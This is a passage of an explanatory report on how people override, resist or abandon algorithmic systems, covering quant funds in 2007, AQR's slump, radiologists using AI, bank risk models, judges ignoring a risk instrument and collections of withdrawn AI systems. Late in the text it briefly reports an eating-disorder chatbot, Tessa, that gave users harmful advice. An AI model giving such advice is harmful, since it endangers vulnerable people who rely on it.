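| Sell everything on Thursday evening | −27.4% | −27.4% |

Keeping every position turned out best, but it was also the riskiest choice. By Thursday evening, a fund that had sold nothing would have had leverage of about 11 to 1, because its capital had shrunk while its positions had not. Its lenders might not have let it hold those positions until Friday.

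The quick rebound is good evidence of a crowded trade, because prices would have had little reason to move back if the patterns behind the strategy had disappeared. But Khandani and Lo think the funds' risk models may have failed because they did not allow for many similar funds selling at once. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said at the time that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations for several days in a row. Such moves are so improbable under a normal distribution that the estimate of risk was almost certainly wrong. A model can therefore choose stocks well but still underestimate how much a fund could lose.

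This account rests on one simulated strategy and other indirect evidence. Khandani and Lo could not tell whether the original seller had been forced to sell. In 2007 they believed some insiders knew what had happened, but a year later they thought even the people involved might not have known everything.

### Renaissance cuts its positions

Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982, was one of the firms caught in the sell-off. Its Medallion fund, which is open almost only to employees, has one of the best records in investing. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman told Ritholtz (2019) that Medallion had earned an average of 39.1% a year after fees over 30 years. Renaissance also ran a much larger fund for outside investors, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund.

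According to Zuckerman's book on Simons, as summarised in Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager*, Simons feared that the firm could not survive much heavier losses. He decided to override the trading system and sell more of the firm's stock positions until the market settled. When both funds became profitable again, some people complained that the gains would have been larger if he had left the system alone, but Simons said he would "make the same decision again."

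Bloomberg puts Medallion's loss at almost $1 billion, about a fifth of the fund, in a matter of days. Its account differs in one important respect, because it has Renaissance's executives only preparing to sell, and about to give in when the market rebounded. Bloomberg concludes that they should not interfere with the models.

Both accounts rely on interviews. Zuckerman spoke to more than 40 current and former employees and spent over ten hours with Simons, whereas the firm's executives declined to comment for Bloomberg's article, so Zuckerman's version is somewhat more credible. Neither account gives the size of the sales or what they cost. The cost cannot have severely damaged Medallion, because Bloomberg reported in November 2007 that the fund had gained more than 50% in the first three quarters, and it ended the year up 85.9%.

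Before the rebound, Simons already suspected that a crowded trade, rather than a broken model, had caused the losses. On 9 August, he wrote to investors in the institutional fund, which had lost 8.7% so far that month. In the letter, quoted in Burton's *Renaissance Technologies Hedge Fund Declines 8.7% in August*, he blamed what appeared to be "a large wave of de-leveraging" by similar funds. He also wrote, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hedge Funds Are Beginning to Disclose Recent Losses*, "The culprit is not our Basic System". Khandani and Lo's reconstruction supports his explanation.

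Simons could not tell from the diagnosis whether to sell. If the other funds had nearly finished selling, prices would soon recover, and Renaissance should keep its positions. If they still had a lot to sell, the losses could continue for days. Nobody could see how much they had left to sell. Renaissance also traded with borrowed money, and lenders can demand repayment before prices recover.

Suppose keeping every position would have earned Medallion an extra 10% of its capital if prices recovered, and lost all of it if they did not. Selling would then have been better if the chance of losing everything was greater than 1 in 11. The true threshold was probably lower, because losing everything would also have cost Medallion's owners many years of future profits.

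Given what Simons knew that week, selling some positions was a reasonable way to protect Medallion. The complaint about lost gains relies on knowing that prices would rebound on Friday. However, the firm might have survived without the sales, which weakens Simons's defence. The case for selling looks weaker for the institutional fund, whose percentage loss was less than half of Medallion's.

CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020) calls the sales panicked and treats them as a case of algorithm aversion. They resemble the behaviour of people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, who lost confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes. But Simons had written that the system was not to blame, and he went on using it. He could have trusted its forecasts and still doubted that the firm had enough capital to wait for them to come true.

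A later incident fits the reviewer's interpretation better. Zuckerman told Ritholtz that when stocks fell in late 2018, Simons, on holiday, phoned the manager of his family's $23 billion fortune to ask whether to buy protection against further losses. Zuckerman thinks Simons was about to make the same mistake as other nervous investors. However, the call concerned personal wealth and did not override Renaissance's system.

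### Investors who chose from the formula's list

Simons could argue that the trading system ignored a danger to the firm. Investors who do not borrow seldom have this reason to override a system, because no lender can force them to sell.

*Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market* (Greenblatt, 2012) compares two kinds of account at Formula Investing. Both used a "magic formula" devised by Joel Greenblatt, a fund manager, which ranks companies by return on capital and by earnings relative to price. In the automatic accounts, the firm bought and sold top-ranked stocks on a fixed schedule. In the self-managed accounts, clients chose stocks from the same list and decided when to trade.

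| | Return over two years |
|---|---|
| Automatic accounts | 84.1% |
| S&P 500 index of large US companies | 62.7% |
| Self-managed accounts | 59.4% |

Greenblatt believes clients avoided companies with well-known problems, including many whose shares later rose the most. The clients also sold after losses or after trailing the market, and bought more after good results.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of these choices. Clients chose their own type of account, and more than 90% chose the automatic one, so the few who managed their own money may have differed in other ways. Greenblatt also had a financial interest in the comparison because he was selling the automatic service.

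Cash could explain much of the gap. Greenblatt mentions that many self-managed clients held more of it after losses. An investor who kept 29% of their money in cash that earned nothing and the rest in an automatic account would have made about 59.7%, without choosing any bad stocks. Holding that much cash was costly while the market rose 62.7%, but it would have reduced losses in a falling market.

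The best self-managed account belonged to a client who bought stocks from the list and then did nothing for two years. Greenblatt reasonably takes this as evidence for trading less, but this client also departed from the formula, which requires replacing the stocks regularly.

It is also doubtful that the formula worked better than an ordinary index fund. LeCompte, in *Does the Magic Formula Produce Enchanting Returns?*, found that the automatic accounts' returns from May 2009 to June 2011 were similar to those of two funds, one holding equal amounts of every S&P 500 stock and the other holding smaller companies. The formula's early lead came entirely from the first month. Had the comparison begun at the end of any month from May 2009 to March 2010, the formula would have finished last of the three.

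LeCompte acknowledges that these 27 months are far too short to show whether the formula beats the market. Clients may have earned less by overriding the formula than they would have in the automatic accounts, but a cheap index fund might have served them about as well as the formula.

### Clients who left AQR

Clients who leave a fund abandon its model altogether, and they can lose money by leaving at the wrong time. Greenblatt describes an extreme case, the best-performing US mutual fund of the 2000s, which earned more than 18% a year. Its average investor, weighted by the amount invested, lost 11% a year, because investors put in so much money after good periods and took so much out after bad ones.

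AQR Capital Management, which Cliff Asness and three colleagues founded in 1998, went through a slump from 2018 to 2020 that lasted much longer than the one in August 2007. Its funds combine several strategies. One of the most important is *value*, which means buying stocks that are cheap relative to measures such as earnings and selling short expensive ones. Value did very badly in those years, and AQR's other strategies did not make up for it.

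According to *Cliff Asness Has Steered Hedge Fund AQR Through Not One, Not Two* (Celarier, 2024), AQR's flagship Absolute Return fund fell by more than 30% from its 2018 peak to its 2020 low. The firm's assets shrank from a peak of $226 billion to less than half that. Asness attributes only a third of the decline in assets to investment losses and the rest to withdrawals, especially by retail investors. AQR closed several mutual funds and lost about 40% of its 1,000 staff through layoffs and departures.

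Asness urged clients to stay. At a 2019 conference, reported in CIO's *At Morningstar*, he admitted that the losses had no simple explanation but said AQR would keep its strategy until it found a "smoking gun". In AQR's *A Gut Punch* (2020), he described days of wondering whether quantitative investing had ever worked. Co-founder John Liew would reply that their edge was small even over a whole year, so losses should not surprise them.

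AQR also looked for signs that the model had broken, partly by checking whether cheap stocks had become cheaper relative to expensive ones. If a company's share price halves while its earnings fall by three-quarters, the stock costs twice as much per dollar of earnings as before, and the lower price may be justified. A recovery is more plausible if the price falls but earnings do not. By late 2020, the gap between cheap and expensive stocks was about as wide as during the technology bubble of 1999–2000.

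Critics argued that the usual measures of value ignored assets such as software and brands, but AQR also found losses just as bad with measures that avoided this problem. Asness added that if other traders had competed away the strategy's edge, it should now earn roughly nothing on average rather than lose heavily for three years.

These tests are more informative than returns alone, but they leave room for doubt. A wide price gap can widen further. A strategy with no edge and an average return of zero can also lose money for three years through bad luck. Asness argued that value investing keeps working partly because it is so painful to stick with. That may be true, but clients of a broken strategy would feel the same pain. He also had a business reason to persuade clients to stay.

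AQR itself departed slightly from its usual mix of strategies by giving value extra weight when it looked extremely cheap. Asness called this "sinning a little", and the firm kept the change small enough that it would be content to hold the new mix forever. The extra weight probably added to AQR's losses in 2020. When value began to recover that November, a portfolio resembling AQR's mix lost still more because its other strategies fell by more than value gained.

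For the hypothetical fund with a 5% edge, a loss of 30 percentage points over three years is about 6.5 times as likely without the edge as with it. A client who started out 90% sure of the edge should have been about 58% sure after that loss. AQR's real fund had different risks, and measuring from the highest point to the lowest exaggerates how bad a period was. Still, the calculation suggests that reasonable clients could have stayed or left.

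Clients who stayed did well. Absolute Return gained 16.8% in 2021, 43.5% in 2022, 18.4% in 2023 and 10.8% in the first eight months of 2024, so $100 in the fund at the end of 2020 would have grown to about $220 by the end of August 2024. Whether leaving was a mistake also depends on where the clients who left moved their money and whether they could have waited.

It is also unclear whether clients left because a model was choosing the investments. Clients evidently leave human managers too. In 2016, according to Bloomberg, investors added $21 billion to quantitative hedge funds and withdrew $60 billion from other hedge funds.

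### The funds that did not survive

August 2007 is a misleading test of whether *systematic* funds, which follow a model, do better than *discretionary* ones, in which people choose the investments. Quantitative funds took almost all the losses in the second week of the month, but an index of market-neutral stock funds lost only 0.39% over the whole month. A fair comparison would need many years of results, adjusted for risk, since a fund can raise its average return by borrowing more.

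The two groups are also hard to separate. Khandani and Lo point out that many traditional stock-pickers now use software to screen stocks and build portfolios, and if Zuckerman is right, Medallion's 2007 results reflect a large human override. A difference in returns between the groups would therefore not measure how well models or people perform on their own.

The available records are also incomplete. Hedge funds choose whether to report to TASS, the database that Khandani and Lo used, and many of the well-known funds that lost money in August 2007 were not in it. When a fund stops reporting, TASS keeps its record in a separate "graveyard" section. Leaving these funds out would make average performance look better than it was, a distortion called *survivorship bias*.

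The number of missing funds can be large. Aaron Brown, who was AQR's chief risk officer during the 2007 crisis, estimates in Bloomberg View's *How the Next Quant Fund Crisis Will Unfold* that about a quarter of quantitative stock funds later closed. Investors withdrew almost two-thirds of the money in such funds over the following 18 months. Brown thinks the August losses may not have been the main reason. Investors who had lost money elsewhere needed cash and took it from the funds that could pay quickly. Many small funds then could not cover their fixed costs, so a fund could close even though its model still worked.

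Survivorship bias also affects the lessons managers pass on. Suppose 100 funds keep all their positions during a crash. Prices recover in time to save 80 of them, and the other 20 collapse. Ten years later, the managers of the 80 surviving funds may all advise never interfering with a model, and an investor who hears only from them will not learn that one fund in five collapsed. Managers who sold and survived may be just as confident that selling was right, although none can show that their fund would otherwise have failed.

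AQR could easily have been one of the missing funds. Value investing did so badly in the firm's first 18 months that Asness feared all its clients might leave. If they had left in early 2000, shortly before value recovered, his argument for patience would have been just as good, but few investors would have heard it.

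## Interviews and workplace studies of the politics of adoption

A fund's returns can show what an override cost, and court records can show how often judges departed from a score. But researchers have to interview people or watch them at work to learn who won the argument over a system, what staff say about it in private, or whether they ever look at it. These studies are usually small, and interviewees may want to justify themselves. The studies are most useful for explaining behaviour that the numbers don't explain.

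### Opening a tool and using it

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months watching 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. Three departments used AI tools, one to help diagnose lung cancer, one for breast cancer and one to estimate the age of children's bones. The radiologists all formed an opinion first and then clicked to display the AI's result, but only the lung specialists regularly took the results into account. The others mostly ignored them. A log of clicks would not have shown this difference, because everyone opened the results.

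The tools do not seem to explain the difference. All three had high published accuracy, and none gave reasons for its results. In every department the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' judgments, and the radiologists were frustrated that they could not tell why. Attitudes to AI were also similar across the departments, and junior and senior staff used the tools in much the same way.

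Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to how radiologists checked the AI's results. A lung scan consists of many thin cross-sections, in which hundreds of small white spots may be normal tissue. A specialist unsure whether a spot is a nodule can scroll through the neighbouring images to see whether it is part of a blood vessel. Mammograms and X-rays allow less of this checking. The lung specialists also worried a great deal about missing something, and one said that a result of no nodules "puts a big smile on my face".

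This fits Sánchez's suggestion that people use advice better when they can check it easily. But the three departments differed in several ways, and the lung specialists' greater use of the tool does not prove they made better diagnoses. The fieldwork also dates from 2019. AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, though a more accurate tool that gives no reasons could be just as hard to check. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol describe the field as stuck "between distrust and dependence". They want clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists, much as Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their experiment.

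### Models that decide and models that inform

Banks with similar risk models can use them very differently. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) draws on 75 interviews at two banks and 53 at five others, conducted between 2001 and 2010. The paper uses invented names for all seven banks. Their models estimated *economic capital*, roughly the most a business is likely to lose. For example, a bank might set it at the loss it expects to exceed in only one year in 100.

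At four of the banks, senior risk officers tried to measure as many risks as possible and let the results guide decisions. Fraser Bank tied pay to profit after a charge for economic capital, so a unit that took more risk had to earn more to do equally well. Bank A's chief risk officer wanted automated rules to make as many decisions as possible, with people checking that the rules suited each case.

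Risk officers at the other three banks treated the models' output as a starting point for discussion. In one division of Goethebank, people in risk meetings spent 15 to 30 minutes on the numbers and 45 to 90 minutes on matters they could not quantify. At Bank E, the deputy chief risk officer turned down a loan to a US sugar company with excellent finances because its business relied on government subsidies. The subsidies ended and the company failed. Soft information like this can justify an override, although people probably remember their successful overrides better than their mistaken ones.

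The study does not establish which approach works better, because seven banks with different businesses are too few for a fair comparison. Banks A and B, which both relied heavily on measurement, did suffer significant losses in the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

Traders can also use a model without believing it. In *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) summarise research by Daniel Beunza and David Stark, who found that traders knew their models could be wrong. The traders used the models to infer other people's beliefs from market prices, then compared those beliefs with their own. In *Model Talk*, Hansen (2021) also interviewed people who work with models in quantitative finance, to study how an organisation's norms affect the way its staff see and use models.

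Interviews are weaker evidence about when traders stop or change a running algorithm, because a trader may remember one dramatic week, such as Renaissance's in August 2007, and forget dozens of routine interventions. Trading logs could show when those interventions happened, but researchers would still need to ask why.

### Advice that managers can use for surveillance

People may resist a system because it threatens their professional authority, their right to decide by their own judgement. The sociologist Angèle Christin observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York, and gathered information on four criminal courts in the United States and France. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), newsroom managers had software installed on every computer to track how many people read each article. Some writers ignored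 it, and others avoided it on principle. Many judges and prosecutors likewise did not use the risk scores their courts had adopted.

Christin (2017), in *Algorithms in practice*, calls the gap between a system's intended and actual effects *decoupling*. Journalists and lawyers created this gap by dragging their feet, gaming the system or criticising it openly. The two groups did very different work under different pressures, so their similar tactics suggest that the cause was not just a defect in one product.

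Workers may resist a technology because they fear that managers will use it to monitor them and limit their discretion. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes this fear among the Los Angeles police officers Sarah Brayne studied, who used crime-prediction software, and the legal professionals Christin studied. Some people deliberately spoiled the data to make the system useless. Resistance was strongest where a tool meant to help with decisions also gave managers more control over staff.

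Managers could reduce this fear by promising not to use a system to assess individuals. But that would make it harder to measure override accuracy, which requires a record of what each overseer decided and what happened next. Staff who expect to be punished for their overrides may falsify the record or stop overriding. A manager could instead publish results only for the whole team, but would then not know which members need help.

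Remarks about authority can also be misleading. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about a new risk instrument, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges dislike being told what to do, though none of the nine thought this applied to them. Yet most of the 15 said they complied with sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion much more directly than the instrument does, and many wanted more data when passing sentence. Pruss therefore looked for other reasons they ignored the instrument.

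### Blame for following and blame for overriding

An overseer may expect more blame for wrongly overriding a system than for wrongly following it, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. A loan officer who expects three times as much blame for a wrong override, and who wants to avoid blame, will follow the system unless they are at least 75% sure it is wrong.

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 13 interviews with 19 experts on consumer credit, ten of whom worked for German lenders. A typical system shows branch staff a green light to approve a loan, a red light to reject it, or a yellow light if it cannot decide. Yellow cases go to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system. Züger and colleagues conclude that staff may be less willing to depart from a recommendation if they fear serious consequences for a wrong decision. They did not measure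 how much this fear changed the override rate.

Even a successful override may go unrecognised. When the deputy chief risk officer at Bank E refused a loan to the sugar company, colleagues grumbled, and nobody congratulated the officer after the company failed. The refusal had saved the bank from a large loss, but the avoided loss did not appear in the accounts, where people might have noticed it.

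Risk officers elsewhere avoided blame by defining their jobs narrowly. After the financial crisis, Bank B's director of risk methodologies said the board had made the decisions that led to losses, and it was "not my job" even to suggest alternatives. That may have described the job accurately, but if the people who understand a model's limits have no duty to warn about them, and the board does not know what to ask, nobody is responsible for catching the model's errors.

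Blame can also fall on a person who had little chance to prevent a mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. In her comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers.

Legal scholars have raised the same concern about human overseers. Züger and colleagues cite Ben Wagner's criticism that a company can add a person to an automated process so that someone is liable, even if that person just approves the system's recommendations. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise organisations that use people to absorb liability without explaining the role or training them for it.

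Making overseers liable for every error they let through would not solve this problem. If the loan officer were blamed three times as much for wrongly following the system as for wrongly overriding it, the officer would override whenever the chance of an error was above 25%, and most of those overrides could be wrong. To avoid distorting the decision, the lender would have to blame each kind of mistake in proportion to the harm it does. It would also have to give the officer enough time and information to tell when the system is wrong.

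### Systems adopted to satisfy outsiders

Organisations sometimes adopt a system because legislators, regulators or auditors expect one, whether or not their staff want it. Adopting it gives them *outward legitimacy*, the appearance of making decisions properly. In Mikes's study, the chief risk officer at Bank D said the bank used models partly "because we have to".

One example is the risk instrument that Pennsylvania's legislature required the state's Sentencing Commission to develop in 2010. The instrument gives each defendant points for facts such as age and previous convictions. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The total ranges from 0 to 18 and estimates the risk of a new conviction within three years of leaving prison.

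After years of public opposition, the commission removed the most controversial features, including the display of the score. The version that courts began using in July 2020 shows judges only the words "Additional Information" if a defendant's risk is low or high. The label is a suggestion to order a report on the defendant, which might show that the defendant is a good candidate for an alternative to prison.

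Only two of the 15 judges regularly looked at the label, and neither could recall it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. The others ignored it for various reasons. Most judges had settled habits about when to order reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. Many did not know where on the form the label appeared. One did not believe that their county used such an instrument and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's training, but training may not have been enough, since another judge was attending an online course in the background while talking to Pruss.

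Pruss approached 86 judges to find these 15, and those who agreed were probably more interested in risk instruments than most. Their lack of interest is therefore stronger evidence that judges in general were uninterested. The commission's own analysis is consistent with the interviews, since it showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. The commission had met its legal duty, but the instrument had no apparent effect on sentencing.

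The system the judges rejected may not have been working. Outside auditors had advised dropping the high-risk category because it was inaccurate, but the commission instead raised the score needed to enter it. Even an accurate label would have helped only if the reports improved sentences. Getting a report could take 60 days or more, so a low-risk defendant might spend longer in jail awaiting a minor sentence.

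Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had a department to assess the risks of its deals, but executives later admitted that they had routinely ignored its analyses. According to Risk Management Magazine's *The True Character of Risk* (2016), the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, boasted that he had chosen someone compliant to run the department. An outsider who checked only whether Enron had a risk process would not have learned that executives ignored it.

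### A credit model that its users distrusted

Outside approval can also keep people using a model they distrust. Before the financial crisis, banks packaged corporate bonds and other debts into *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs), which they divided into layers. Investors in the lowest layer took the first losses, and those in the top layer lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. The value of a layer therefore depended on how likely borrowers were to default together, which banks estimated with a family of models called the *Gaussian copula*.

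In these models, correlation measures how strongly the fortunes of different borrowers are linked. If the standard version had been right, one correlation figure would have matched the market prices of every layer of a package, but banks always needed a higher figure for the top layer than for the middle ones. They adjusted the model to fit the prices, but many of its users regarded this as a fudge.

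MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight *quants*, the mathematicians who build financial models, before the crisis began in 2007. Five gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four of them were critical, and three of those four had helped to develop it. MacKenzie and Spears explain in a companion paper, *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, that these early interviews are especially valuable because people interviewed after the crisis might have wanted to avoid blame. Five people are still a small group, and losses in the same market in 2005 may have influenced their views.

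Until about 2005, quants saw no good alternative to the existing model for pricing CDOs. Better models then appeared, but nearly all banks kept the old one, in large part because of how they paid traders. A trader who sold a ten-year deal for 100 when it was worth 95 would want the bank to record the profit of 5 immediately, because that would increase the trader's bonus that year. If the bank recorded only a tenth of the profit each year, the trader would probably leave before collecting most of the reward.

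Auditors became stricter after the collapse of Enron, which had recorded future profits too freely. They wanted evidence that a bank had valued a deal correctly and had *hedged* it, which means making other trades to offset the deal's risks. Auditors generally accepted valuations from the Gaussian copula model because it was the market standard. Risk controllers used it to judge the hedges, so a trader who relied on a very different model might not have been allowed to make the deal. One quant told MacKenzie and Spears that a model's most important role was as "a device for being able to book P&L", or record a profit.

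Even a quant with a much better model could have lost money by using it. Other banks would have kept pricing with the old one, so hedges based on the better model could have produced losses for years. The quant might have left the bank before anyone could show that the new model was right. JPMorgan's quants had developed the standard version of the Gaussian copula, but the bank did not value its own deals with it until a year later, after everyone else had adopted it.

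Whether the Gaussian copula worked depends on the measure. It helped banks predict each other's prices, agree on the terms of complicated deals and satisfy their auditors, but its users thought it was a badly flawed description of how borrowers default. A bank that checked only whether its prices matched the market's would have had little reason to stop using the model.

### Who backs the system

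A system that threatens powerful people in an organisation needs a powerful supporter. At Goethebank, the economic capital team noticed growing risk in the insurance division's share portfolio during the 2002 crisis among European insurers. Managers acted only after the losses appeared in the accounts.

The team's head then proposed making economic capital central to how Goethebank monitored performance. The department already responsible for that monitoring resented the competition, and its head argued that anyone who read the existing figures carefully could have learned a lot from them. The bank's chief risk officers did not support the proposal, and the team's head withdrew it and left.

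One early warning is not enough to show that the new measure was better, since the team may also have raised false alarms. The bank could have compared the two measures over several years, but the chief risk officers did not support the proposal, and it went no further.

A similar conflict at Fraser Bank ended differently. The bank's economic capital team believed that some businesses were taking more risk than the existing method measured. It proposed a new method that would have assigned much more capital to the bank's fastest-growing and most profitable business. That business attacked the method as unlike anyone else's and accused the team's head of a personal vendetta. After two years of argument, the head and the rest of the team left.

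Fraser then appointed a director to oversee all risk measurement, and the director gave the vacant job to a physicist from the business that had won the argument. The physicist set up a steering group that included the bank's most powerful businesses. In November 2002 everyone approved a method that was close to the industry average and raised capital charges for every division, without a radical change for any of them.

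Outsiders cannot tell whether the rejected method was more accurate. Senior managers and the affected businesses supported the approved method, partly because it required less of the strongest business. An organisation may therefore have to choose between a model that its staff will use and one that measures risk better. A founder who believes in a model can protect it from such internal bargaining, as at Renaissance and AQR, but not from clients who want to leave.

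### What the resisters know

Staff who resist a system often know about real faults in it, even though these mechanisms make their resistance look like office politics. One of Züger and colleagues' interviewees described a customer whose severance pay was enough to live on for the ten months until his pension started. The lender's system would have rejected him because it registered only that he had no income. Another interviewee recalled handling a home loan manually because the system could not deal with parents on parental leave.

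In Pennsylvania, four judges were knowledgeable advocates of risk assessment tools, but only one of them regularly consulted the state's instrument. Another, a self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment, preferred the more detailed tool that the local probation department already used. A general dislike of algorithms therefore cannot explain these judges' preferences among tools.

Staff also learn about faults by working around them. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala's *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems* introduces several studies of this work in public services. Marja Alastalo and Iiris Lehto observed a Finnish healthcare team whose software robot checked patient data but needed constant human help. Minna Ruckenstein found that a new healthcare data platform had disrupted doctors' routines and left them with repetitive repair work. Kevin Carillon watched staff at a public broadcaster patch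 a recommendation system to keep it running without fixing the cause of its breakdowns.

When staff correct a system's output, a manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the system performs well. A fair comparison with the alternative should include the hours staff spend on corrections. Workarounds can also keep a fault hidden, as may have happened with Allegheny County's faulty scores.

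However, objections based on first-hand experience can be wrong. Nearly all the judges Pruss interviewed misunderstood the instrument in some way, and one wrongly believed that it favoured sex offenders. In Germany, an adviser told Züger and colleagues that some credit staff rejected good customers because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. The staff in these cases may have felt as certain as the adviser who spotted the problem with severance pay.

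An organisation can investigate an objection more easily when the objection identifies a particular fault. If the complaint is about severance pay, for example, a lender can count the applicants who have it and follow those whom staff approve manually. The lender can do much less with a complaint that the system ignores people's humanity, though asking for examples may reveal a missing field on the form. Someone must also be willing to act on the findings. The quants who criticised the Gaussian copula could describe its defects precisely, but their banks had built bonuses, audits and risk controls around it.

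## Collections of cases in which organisations withdrew a system

Banks kept using the Gaussian copula for years after some of its developers had criticised it, but other organisations have abandoned their systems, occasionally within hours of a complaint. Three research teams have collected examples of abandonment. The collections help explain how it happens, but they are much less useful for judging whether it was a good idea, because few of the cases compare the system with what replaced it.

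### How the researchers found their cases

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab looked for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports, official documents and websites. They found 61 cases and studied 12 in detail, interviewing 23 people. Of the 61 cases, 32 were in policing and law, and 12 concerned welfare benefit fraud. Public bodies stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that came before any known use.

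Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. At least one organisation had abandoned the algorithm in 24 of them. They found the cases through research articles, incident databases and experts, including activists, and favoured those with enough public documents to build a timeline.

"The Fall of an Algorithm" describes a typical campaign against an algorithm in six phases. In *discovery*, people learn that the algorithm exists or does harm. In *diagnosis*, critics collect evidence, for example by testing the algorithm or requesting official records. *Dissemination* spreads their concerns through the press, social media or protests, and *dialogue* is the exchange that follows with the algorithm's owner. The *decision* is whether to repair the algorithm, abandon it or leave it alone. *Death*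 covers what happens after an abandonment. A campaign can skip a phase or go through it several times.

One of the shorter campaigns concerned Tessa, a chatbot run by a US charity for people with eating disorders. A user posted on Instagram that Tessa had given harmful advice. A vice-president of the charity accused the user of lying, but withdrew the accusation after other users protested. The charity then abandoned the chatbot. It had dismissed its hotline staff shortly before, so the hotline, the obvious alternative to Tessa, was no longer available either.

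In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) began with a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 143 had a word such as "suspension" or "withdrawal" in the field for the organisation's response. Chappidi and Singh removed 52 of these, including cases in which the organisation had only updated the system or had brought it back. In 77 of the remaining 91 cases (85%), the organisation abandoned the system after deploying it.

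Projects that end without publicity rarely appear in such a database, so Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. The 28 practitioners who qualified described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned.

### Why the reasons depend on the source

Chappidi and Singh sorted the reasons for abandonment into six categories, and most cases had more than one reason. The table below gives a range where the counts in the paper's text differ from those in the paper's table. The survey column includes the five systems that organisations kept despite a practitioner's objections.

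| Reason | 91 cases from the incident database | 17 cases from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or loss of privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or pressure from users, staff, campaigners and others | 45–48 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37–38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, including poor performance | 23–26 | 14 |
| Shortage of money, computing power or expertise | 4 | 9 |
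| Organisational reasons, such as changed priorities | 3–10 | 9 |

Harm, public pressure and law are the main reasons in the first column, while the practitioners mostly reported technical problems, cost and changes of plan. Most of this difference could come from how the cases reached the researchers. Suppose organisations drop 1,000 systems in a year, 100 of them after a public scandal and 900 for quieter reasons. If a database includes half of the scandals and 1% of the rest, it will contain 50 scandals and nine other cases. A reader would conclude that 85% of withdrawals follow a scandal, when the true figure is 10%.

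The same selection inflates the share of systems abandoned after deployment, because a system that nobody has used rarely causes a scandal. Only one of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey had been deployed when its problems arose. The survey also includes projects that would not have made the news. One team wanted to identify high-risk labour operations at sea but struggled to establish which vessels had broken the rules. Another gave up building its own large language model, partly because it lacked data and computing power.

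The survey is small, the practitioners volunteered through professional networks, and people who build a system may be more willing to report a shortage of data than a complaint about discrimination. It is good evidence that organisations drop systems for reasons that don't appear in incident databases, but it doesn't reliably show how common each reason is.

Redden and colleagues' collection falls in between. Officials' doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 of the 61 cancellations, criticism or protest by civil society to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. The researchers read government documents and talked to experts, so they probably learned of more internal doubts than a search of news reports would have found. But officials can doubt a system's effectiveness without having measured it. The "legal action" category is broad and includes nine cases in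 which city councils voted to ban facial recognition or predictive policing.

Johnson and colleagues count a decision as abandonment only if the reason was actual or potential harm, so their collection would exclude a company that dropped a harmless but expensive system. An owner's stated reason for withdrawing a system may also be incomplete. Chappidi and Singh mention Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University that drew criticism over misinformation. In a public statement about its withdrawal, a Stanford spokesperson discussed only the cost of maintaining it.

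The collections share sources and cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Johnson and colleagues searched the database that Chappidi and Singh later used. Johnson and colleagues and Redden and colleagues both included PredPol, software that predicts where crime will happen.

How quickly an organisation withdraws a system seems to depend heavily on publicity. In Johnson and colleagues' cases, owners abandoned consumer products such as chatbots sooner than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. Anyone can test a chatbot and post the result, whereas police in Pittsburgh tried out predictive software for over a year before the public heard of it. Stopping a system through the courts took longest. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their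 clients' home care. The 40 cases were hand-picked, but if these patterns hold more widely, organisations may withdraw a visible system with a few embarrassing errors sooner than an obscure one with many serious errors.

### Whether the replacement was better

All three teams classified their cases by features such as the stage, the reason or the type of harm, but none classified them by whether the system did better than its replacement.

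Suppose a newspaper finds that the invented lender's model has unfairly declined 20 people, and the managers abandon the model. Officers at the North branch made 890 correct decisions in 1,000 with its help. Without it they would make about 780, if they are as good as the lender's average officer. The 110 extra mistakes a month at North would probably never appear in a database of AI incidents, because people would make them.

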